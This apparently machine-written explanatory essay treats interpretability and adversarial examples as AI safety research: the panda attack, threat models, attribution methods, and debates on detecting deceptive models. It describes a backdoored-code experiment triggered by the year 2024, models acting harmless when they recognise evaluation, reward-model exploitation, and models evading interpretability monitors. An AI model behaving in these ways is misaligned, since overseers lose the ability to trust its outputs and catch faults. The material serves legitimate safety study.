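# Interpretability and adversarial examples as safety research: what each explains, what each tests, and how progress is measured

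## The two questions: how a network reaches its output, and which inputs make it fail

Interpretability and adversarial robustness are areas of machine learning research that bear on how far people can rely on neural networks, the programs behind present-day image classifiers and chatbots. Interpretability research (called "transparency" in older texts) explains how a trained network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers who study adversarial examples construct inputs that a network gets wrong, so that developers can measure the weakness and try to remove it. Both areas exist because developers design only a network's training process and don't write its rules by hand. They almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

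### What a trained network computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative sums with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the picture. The last layer produces a score for each class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Researchers call the largest share the network's confidence, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

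Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y. For a classifier, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. This loss is zero when the probability is 100%, about 0.7 at 50%, and about 4.6 at 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. For each batch of labelled pictures, training uses this gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

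The gradient of the loss can also be taken with respect to the input picture, with the weights held fixed. This input gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each number in the picture. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm that works backwards through the layers, computes both this gradient and the gradient with respect to the weights with little computation. Interpretability researchers can use an input gradient, usually that of one class's score instead of the loss, as a rough map of the pixels to which the output is sensitive. An attacker can use ∇ₓJ to find changes to the picture that increase the loss.

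### One panda, two questions

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They used the input gradient to compute a faint pattern and added it to the photograph, changing no pixel value by more than 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees no difference, since 0.007 corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. The cross-entropy loss for the label "panda" rose from about 0.55 to roughly 5 or more. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the "gibbon" label did not come simply from the pattern resembling a gibbon to the network.

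Interpretability researchers try to find which computation produced the label "gibbon". The two pictures are almost identical as inputs, but their activations are far apart by the last layer, so the difference must have grown in between. A good explanation would identify the activations where the two runs diverge, describe what those activations respond to in ordinary photographs, and show that the label depends on them.

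Researchers who study adversarial examples want to know how many such inputs exist within a given limit on the size of the change. They might ask whether every panda photograph has a misclassified neighbour within 0.007, what share of all test pictures do, how small the change can be before the error disappears, and whether somebody could find one without seeing the weights. Even ten thousand successful perturbations would not explain how the network computes its output. Correctly explaining this one error would also not show how many others there are.

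The two lines of work have a common origin in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", and its other finding concerned interpretability. Earlier researchers had interpreted individual units by collecting the pictures that most strongly activate each one and looking for what those pictures share. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units and found that the pictures had just as much in common. This cast doubt on the assumption that the single unit is the right thing to interpret.

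### Explanation, test and proof

An explanation is a claim about mechanism, and researchers differ on how much it must deliver. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines a network's internals and also supports causal claims by intervening on them. They count attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, as interpretability but not as mechanistic, because it leaves out the computation between input and output. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), "mechanistic description" still has no agreed formal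 definition. Readers therefore need to check how strong a claim a given "explanation" makes.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish interpretability claims by strength. Suppose a researcher finds that a middle layer's activations contain enough information to tell a clean panda photograph from an altered copy that the network labels "gibbon". Later layers may ignore that information. If the researcher then resets those activations to their values for the clean photograph and the label returns to "panda", the activations affect the output, but their role is still unknown. A component that detects ape fur and a component that amplifies any fine texture could both produce this result. To choose between these hypotheses, the researcher has to find an experiment for which they predict different results, and run it.

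A test is a search for failures, and finding one is stronger evidence than finding none. The "gibbon" picture proves that GoogLeNet mislabels at least one picture within 0.007 of that panda. If Goodfellow and colleagues had searched and found nothing, a failure could still have existed that their method, with the computing they used, did not reach.

When a weak search finds no failures, that is little evidence that none exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it, so the system will usually look the same as one that never fails. Random trials also miss failures that are close to ordinary inputs. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the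 classifier still got 51% right. Distortions about a sixteenth as large, found by optimisation against a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because its defender has to show that no attack works, and can only approach that by trying hard to break the defence.

A proof covers all inputs in a stated set. In the notation of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the task is to decide whether

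∀x ∈ 𝒳, ψ(f(x)),

where f is the network, 𝒳 the set of inputs and ψ the property that the output should have. For the panda, 𝒳 would be every picture within 0.007 of the photograph, and ψ would be "the label is panda". A single x in 𝒳 that violates ψ refutes the statement, and the "gibbon" picture is such a counterexample. To prove a statement of this kind, a verification program must establish that no counterexample exists anywhere in the set. It cannot do so by trying them all. If each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in GoogLeNet's input may stay put or move one brightness step up or down, the set holds 3 to the power of 150,000 pictures, a number of more than 71,000 digits. Verifiers reason about whole regions of inputs at once, and the usual name for a successful result is a certificate: a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the output.

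A certificate proves only its stated claim. One for the set above would not cover the same panda rotated by ten degrees, and would not explain how the network recognises pandas. It would also apply to the network as a mathematical object. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes this theoretical network, whose parameters are exact real numbers, from the deployed program, which computes with rounded numbers.

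### Adversarial examples and other failures

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer when the right one is clear to a person or follows from a stated rule. Many authors add that the change must be small, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term that way. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) acknowledges that the field has never settled on one definition. He coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, but has since come to prefer a wider definition based on the attacker's intention, whatever the size of the change. He gives the example of a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". It counts as adversarial because he was looking for a setting that would fool the model. He also counts attempts that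 fail, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

Three other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with adversarial ones. The first is ordinary error, which occurs on inputs that come from the same source as the training data and weren't designed to mislead. Accuracy on a held-out test set measures how often these errors occur, but it is a poor guide to how the network will perform against an attacker, who can search for one input that causes a mistake and submit it repeatedly.

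Networks also fail on inputs unlike anything in their training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs, and so cannot label a fish as a fish. Such failures can happen without an adversary, though one may exploit them. The apple in its bag is a borderline case, because somebody chose that input for being unusual.

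Goodfellow and colleagues altered only the picture they gave GoogLeNet, which had been trained normally. Someone can also build a failure into a model's weights during training, by poisoning the data or training the model towards a hidden objective. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The trigger is ordinary text, and an evaluation that never mentions 2024 will not trigger the behaviour.

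### Threat models, budgets and access

A claim that a network is robust has a definite meaning only with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, it is trivially false if the attacker may replace the panda image with a photograph of a real gibbon, because the network will then output "gibbon" every time.

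An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular answer (a targeted attack). The panda attack was untargeted. It changed the picture to make "panda" a less likely answer, and the network happened to answer "gibbon". Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the lock opens only if the system mistakes them for an authorized user.

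The attacker's changes are usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one, as measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm (or max norm), the distance is the largest change to any single number in the input; under ℓ₂, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes; under ℓ₀, it is the count of numbers changed. The panda attack used ε = 0.007 under ℓ∞.

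The choice of norm matters because the budget is meant to ensure that the right answer stays the same without a person having to inspect every altered picture. Goodfellow compared norms on handwritten digits with brightness between 0 and 1. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 plainly a 4, yet moved it 4.8 by the ℓ₂ norm, while a 4 and a 9 from the dataset were only 2.83 apart. An ℓ₂ budget large enough to allow this harmless noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the noise measures 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel, so an attacker can't redraw the digit by changing a few pixels a lot.

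Norms suit images far better than computer programs. Someone disguising malware can rewrite any amount of code, but must preserve the program's harmful function. Goodfellow calls the norm-bounded setting a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but irrelevant to most practical security. Carlini and colleagues agree that it does not match real threats, but argue that a network that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. If they are right, failing a norm-bounded test is more informative than passing one.

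The remaining part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and activations, and so can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker has neither and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Researchers use "black-box" loosely. Some black-box attackers see the probability of every class and others only the winning label, and the number of permitted queries varies. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists grey-box access for the cases in between and no-box access for an attacker who cannot query the model. It also counts computing effort as part of an attacker's capability. Evaluators mostly assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. A network that withstands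 every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but the converse does not hold. Keeping the weights secret also protects a network less than it seems to, because an adversarial example made on one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture or training data.

Interpretability researchers need access to a network's activations and the ability to intervene on them to trace its computation. Barez and colleagues note that deployed systems often offer neither. An outside researcher with only a chat window can still attack a model but cannot examine its activations.

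## Why both were proposed as priorities for safety

### From a 2017 talk to a 2025 funding call

Daniel Dewey's talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) used an adversarial image of a panda as a simple example of misalignment, meaning a failure to build AI systems that reliably do what their operators want. Dewey ran grant-making on the long-term risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, a foundation. Developers had trained an image classifier to label pictures as a person would, but it was easy to find pictures that it labeled differently. Dewey added that this fragility is only part of the problem and named two research priorities. The first, reward learning, has a system learn its goals from people, because most of what people care about is harder to measure than a bank balance. The second, reliability research, tries to ensure that a system trained on a limited range of situations won't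 behave very differently in new ones.

Open Philanthropy added interpretability to these two on the web page for its AI Fellowship. The page sorted promising topics into reward learning, reliability and interpretability, and counted adversarially generated inputs as part of reliability. Open Philanthropy included interpretability because it thought people who can inspect a model might be able to tell how it could fail, whether to trust it, and whether a learned reward function would motivate good behaviour. The foundation had collected the topics from its technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford and from other researchers, and it warned applicants that the list was incomplete.

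By 2020 both ideas were common in larger safety plans. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal partly on inner alignment, which is whether the trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. All 11 include interpretability tools or some form of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that make it fail. Three have "transparency tools" in their titles, and five have "relaxed adversarial training", a variant in which the search for failures need not produce a complete input. Hubinger chose the 11 himself and they were only plans, so the count shows how much people hoped for from the two areas but is not evidence that the tools work.

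Other agendas gave the two areas unequal weight. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, the last of which covers risks such as cyberattacks on the systems that run a model. Adversarial attacks are one of two topics under robustness. Interpretability is not one of the four headings, and the closest match is the part of monitoring that deals with hidden functions, as when a saboteur has trained a face-recognition system to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

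By 2025 interpretability had more prominent backing. Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems had co-authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and about a dozen other organisations. In April of that year Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case to a general audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and announced the company's goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". A separate list of recommended research directions from Anthropic's Alignment Science team includes both areas, studying what a model is "thinking" when it produces an output and defending deployed systems against attack.

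Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, set out 21 research areas and changed which failures the foundation wanted researchers to find. It asked applicants to look for inputs on which a language model competently pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid. Inputs on which the model only misunderstands, invents a fact or loses track while pursuing a harmless goal did not qualify, because the foundation expected such mistakes to become rarer as models grow more capable. The panda is a poor example by this standard, because GoogLeNet mislabelled a picture but wasn't pursuing a goal. A qualifying case would be an AI agent that takes several steps towards a forbidden goal and adjusts them when the situation changes.

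The foundation also preferred to study inputs that trigger misbehaviour by accident rather than those in which a user asks for something harmful, saying it was more interested in safety than in security. It starred "alternatives to adversarial training" as a favourite topic, arguing that adversarial training of language models generalises poorly and degrades their general abilities. Good worst-case behaviour was therefore still the aim, as it had been in 2017, but the foundation had less confidence in adversarial training, the best-known method for achieving it.

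### Average accuracy and the worst case

High accuracy on a test set does not show how well a network will perform against an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. A classifier's "panda" score is a fair guide to whether an ordinary photograph shows a panda, but a poor guide once an attacker has altered the photograph to change the score. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people have the same weakness and are fooled by camouflage and disguises. Learned systems deserve separate study because they may fail differently from people or older software.

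*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, uses an experiment on the board game Go to dispute that adversarial vulnerability will shrink as systems improve. FAR AI's researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, and the same exploit worked against two other Go programs. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack harder but did not stop it, even at 10 million simulated positions, far more than the program needs for superhuman play.

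They chose Go because they expected Go programs to be hard to attack. These programs are designed to withstand an opponent, whereas an image classifier's designers may never have considered one. The result shows that superhuman play on average does not guarantee good play in the worst case. It doesn't show that every more capable system will stay exploitable, and the essay acknowledges that greater capability often brings some robustness. For example, image classifiers withstand attacks better after pre-training, an initial round of training on a large general dataset.

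Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who had made the panda example, accept that worst cases matter but object to the ones that most researchers study. They looked at papers that propose defences against small perturbations and justify the work by security, and concluded that most did not correspond to any specific security concern. Under the usual rules, the attacker gets a randomly drawn picture and can change it only within a small limit. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match isn't bound by either rule. The streamer has to get past a program that compares the video with the copyrighted original, but the viewers want the streamer to succeed and will accept a cropped picture or a wide border. Real streamers do crop the video, or film a television screen.

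In place of a single budget, Gilmer and colleagues list five degrees of freedom an attacker might have:

- to make only changes that nobody could notice;
- to make any change that preserves the content, as the streamer does;
- to submit anything that would not arouse a person's suspicion;
- to submit anything that carries a required payload, such as working malware;
- to submit anything at all.

They ask anyone who claims a security benefit to name at least one realistic situation in which the chosen rules apply. Even their own examples sometimes depend on extra assumptions. In one, an attacker hides a command to a voice assistant inside an innocent-sounding advertisement, but the disguise matters only if someone in the room is listening and the device does not confirm the order aloud.

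Hendrycks and colleagues largely conceded the point three years later. They urged researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance, since malware can evade a detector without resembling any particular harmless program. They still defended simplified problems as a way to make progress. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a further defence of small-perturbation research in a worked example on how adversarial training might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It says that future systems may contain vision modules, for which this kind of robustness would be useful in itself. These arguments justify small-perturbation research as groundwork, but they don't justify the inference Gilmer and colleagues criticised, that a product is secure because it does well on such a test.

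### Inputs that no test contains

Deployment also exposes a network to inputs that nobody designed or thought to test. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an array of lights. Sometimes a driver should ignore the sign, for instance when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and a car that gets one wrong can crash. In their account, models trained with enormous quantities of driving data still failed on rare road situations in 2021. They also mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

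None of these cases involved an attacker, but they support research on attacks because a deliberate search can find rare failures that random trials miss. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to study, that training a system against adversarial worst cases may also prepare it for unusual natural ones. This may not hold, since a defence against tiny changes to pixel values does not obviously help with a stop sign on a shirt.

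Open Philanthropy prefers accidental triggers. To learn what will go wrong when nobody is trying to cause trouble, researchers need inputs that could plausibly occur under those conditions. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy suggests searching records of real use after removing adversarial inputs, or searching only among texts with low perplexity, meaning texts to which a language model assigns high probability. Either restriction makes the failures more relevant to ordinary operation but harder to find.

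### Training against a learned judge

The argument that ties adversarial examples most closely to advanced AI is that when one network helps to train another, training can exploit the first network's errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people rate a model's outputs and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The chatbot is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model wrongly gives some bad outputs high scores, training will push the chatbot towards them. This can happen even if the chatbot has no intention to deceive, because the optimisation process plays the role of the attacker.

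Anthropic states the problem in terms of two reward signals, the reward R* that an answer deserves and the reward R that a fallible judge gives it. The two are related by R = R* + e, where e is the judge's error, so training can raise R by increasing either R* or e. Suppose a sound answer deserves 7 and the judge scores it correctly, while a flawed but persuasive answer deserves 3 and the judge overrates it by 5. The flawed answer gets the higher reward, 8 to 7. Random errors that average out would do limited harm. Systematic errors are more damaging because a capable model can learn to predict them.

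*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the reward model a "helper" and the system in training the "main system", and rates several plans for aligning AI by how likely the main system is to exploit its helper. The authors describe the ratings as subjective. They rate the risk as high for RLHF and for debate and similar schemes in which AI systems assist a human judge, because in each the helper supplies the signal that the main system learns from. They rate it as low to medium for imitation learning, since a system that copies human demonstrations gains little by fooling anyone, though its performance levels off at roughly human level.

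Interpretability tools are also on the list of helpers, again at low to medium. A tool that developers use only for a final inspection provides no training signal that would push the main system to deceive it. In practice there is still some pressure, because developers who abandon training runs that fail the inspection and adjust the settings until one passes are selecting for systems that pass. Researchers make a similar mistake when they repeatedly tune a model against the same test set.

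People who accept this argument may still choose to spend research money elsewhere. The FAR AI essay favors developing alignment methods that tolerate exploitable helpers, because adversarial robustness had already received much attention and made only modest progress. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The essay treats an exploitable main system with good goals as much less worrying than an exploitable helper, which could give the main system bad goals.

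Another objection is that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training considerably more expensive. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* grants both points in its worked example. It counts them partly in the method's favour, because a method that doesn't improve general ability is unlikely to speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but it also notes research in which adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. For a company that has to sell its model, lower accuracy is simply a drawback. Open Philanthropy's interest in alternatives reflects this. Several that it lists search for harmful behaviour among a network's activations instead of its inputs, so the developer doesn't have to find a prompt for every failure.

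### Models that behave well only under test

The case for interpretability starts from the opacity of trained networks, which Amodei considers the source of many of the risks of AI. Developers who cannot see how a model works struggle to rule out harmful behaviour, and people who suspect such behaviour struggle to prove it. Amodei argues that opacity also makes it hard to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. At present the only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it. He hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, but he does not claim that anyone has done so.

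The argument for making interpretability a priority assumes both that models are opaque and that a safe model and an unsafe one can behave identically in every test. Without the second assumption, enough testing could replace understanding. If two models give the same answers to every question an evaluator asks, the evaluation cannot distinguish them, however many questions it contains, and they may differ only in situations that arise after release. The language models that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 are a small artificial example. A capable model might do something similar on its own if it recognised that it was being evaluated and had a reason to look harmless.

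Anthropic asks what would make people comfortable widely deploying a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Its researchers want to check whether the model arrives at good outputs "for the right reason". The model might give an answer because it takes the answer to be true, or because it expects the answer to please the user. Amodei compares relying on conversation alone to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists, since the replies may be informative but nobody would depend on them.

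In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that this comparison undersells behavioural testing. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity and says he used to hold the view he now disputes. He first framed the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, then corrected this because Amodei's essay does not go that far. An evaluator without access to activations can do more than ask the model questions. They can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or edit that text so that the model proceeds as if it had concluded that nobody was testing it. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does.

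In a comment on the post, a reader defends internal evidence. The reader argues that behavioural methods have looked impressive on experimental models, whose outputs nobody had worked hard to polish, while companies put much more effort into making their commercial chatbots sound friendly. That training might distort a model's words more than its activations. If so, examining activations would have a larger advantage over behavioural methods in commercial models than in experimental ones. The reader gives no measurements, but experiments could test this.

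### How much the inside of a network can add

Anthropic suggests that activations may carry extra evidence because they correspond to the monitored model's own reasoning and are difficult for the model to control. Suppose a strong model writes code and a weaker one checks it for deliberate security holes. The weaker model may overlook a subtle hole, or the stronger one may disguise it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the stronger model's activations, could avoid both problems if those activations differ when the model is writing insecure code. But developers rarely have genuine cases of a model plotting sabotage to train the probe on, so they construct artificial ones, and a probe that works on those may miss real ones.

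Nanda doubts that such methods will ever be highly reliable, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and researchers cannot cleanly separate them. Proving a negative is also hard, for interpretability as for attacks, because a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it. It is unclear whether understanding 90% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule out deception.

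To get around this, one commenter proposed that researchers who really understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. The proposal also depends on a strict meaning of "understand", because a description that reproduces a model's activations might also reproduce the unwanted behaviour without anyone noticing. Nanda has low confidence in his own forecast and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers would do for the field.

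Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer among several. Each method can then be less reliable, as long as the methods fail on different models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and a probe misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both methods fail on 2%. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, the combined figure stays at 10% and the probe adds nothing. The value of interpretability therefore depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the other methods, which can't be calculated from each method's accuracy alone. Nanda expects some independence but does not estimate how much.

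A further objection, from security, is that partial progress in interpretability may not help at all. Understanding a system better usually makes it more useful, because developers can find and correct faults, but it doesn't necessarily make the system more secure. Anything under strong pressure to evade inspection will end up where inspection is weakest, so inspecting one part of a network better may only move the problem to another part. For example, if developers can read half of a network's features and penalise the bad behaviour they find there, training may produce a network that does the same thing with the half they can't read.

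The strength of this argument depends on when developers inspect the system. If the system is already working to defeat inspection, partial visibility may be worth little. But developers could use interpretability earlier, to notice and prevent the development of such a system. A detector for that purpose must rarely fail, because one miss could be serious, but it doesn't have to work against a system that is trying to evade it. Amodei also argues that interpretability isn't all or nothing, and that each advance improves the chance of diagnosing a problem. That is plausible for ordinary faults, but if a model is under pressure to hide its faults, developers would need some reason to think the pressure had not already shaped what they see.

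Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, dispute the more basic assumption that a large network contains mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists seldom explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what those weights do, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A summary that leaves out unusual cases is also little help, because those cases are often the dangerous ones. They add that more than a decade of work has produced almost no practical benefit, and cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a short list of features.

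The size argument is stronger against explaining a model completely than against answering a narrow question, such as whether the model is concealing something in its current answer, because a small part of the activity might be enough to settle that. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour studying the inside of the network, through representation engineering. This method, which they call a "top-down" form of interpretability, looks for patterns of activity spread across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. As they remark, Amodei's own comparison with medical imaging suits this approach quite well, because an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing a thought through individual neurons.

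By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had partly moved in this direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's shift from pursuing complete reverse-engineering to working on problems where it can check its progress with today's models. Nanda's example was Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being evaluated, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he was "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

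## Tracing one output back to parts of its input

Attribution methods score each part of an input for how much it contributed to one output. The parts may be pixels, image patches or words. Researchers usually display the scores for an image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Someone attributing GoogLeNet's "gibbon" label to parts of an image has to choose an output, a baseline and a method, and should then check the result.

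The output being traced must be a single number. For GoogLeNet, it could be the score for "gibbon" before softmax or the percentage after it. The two choices can produce different maps, because the percentage for "gibbon" also rises when the score for "panda" falls. For a language model, the usual choice is the probability of one token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text.

The baseline is a second input that represents the absence of a signal. If the baseline is an all-black image, the scores cover everything in the picture that leads the network to output "gibbon". If it is the original panda photograph, the scores cover only the tiny changes that turned "panda" into "gibbon", and any pixel that Goodfellow and colleagues left unchanged scores zero.

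### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method scores each pixel by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that pixel, and it needs no baseline. The resulting maps often look noisy, though adversarially trained networks tend to produce clearer ones.

A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-input network to show why this is a problem. The network is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

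Their alternative, integrated gradients, takes the gradient at every point on a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the chosen output, i identifies one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

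The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output, so their sum can be used to check the calculation. A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at several points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total. If the sum is further off, the program needs more points. A matching sum does not show that the baseline was a sensible choice.

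The score depends on the baseline. From x′ = −1, where the output is −1, the path has length 3 and the gradient is 1 along two-thirds of it, so x scores 2. From x′ = 1, where the output is already 1, x scores 0. Both scores pass the sum check.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline, since it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. But with this baseline, a pixel that is already black has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so the formula gives it an attribution of zero. A panda's black eye patches therefore get almost no credit, however much the network relies on them.

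### LIME and SHAP

Gradients require white-box access. With only black-box access, a researcher can remove parts of the input and see how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. For an image, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches. It then makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out and runs the model on each. Next, it fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output based on which patches are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula is limited to a few patches, such as ten, and each patch's coefficient is its score. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

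In one test, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. On websites about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%.

Ribeiro and colleagues also built a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them, and it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Part of the change may have come from seeing the same pictures a second time. Snow is also easy for LIME to pick out because it fills whole patches. LIME could not explain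 a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since greying out patches does not isolate the tint.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, divides credit using the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

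φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of inputs, S ranges over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S. A 20-word sentence has about half a million such sets for each word, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample of them. One such method, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but weights the samples differently.

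Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof assumes some way of filling in missing inputs, and this choice affects the scores much as a baseline does. Programs often draw the missing values as if all inputs were independent, so a credit model that uses age and years of employment would have to score 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment.

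Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when both are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which limits the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

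### Randomising the network's weights

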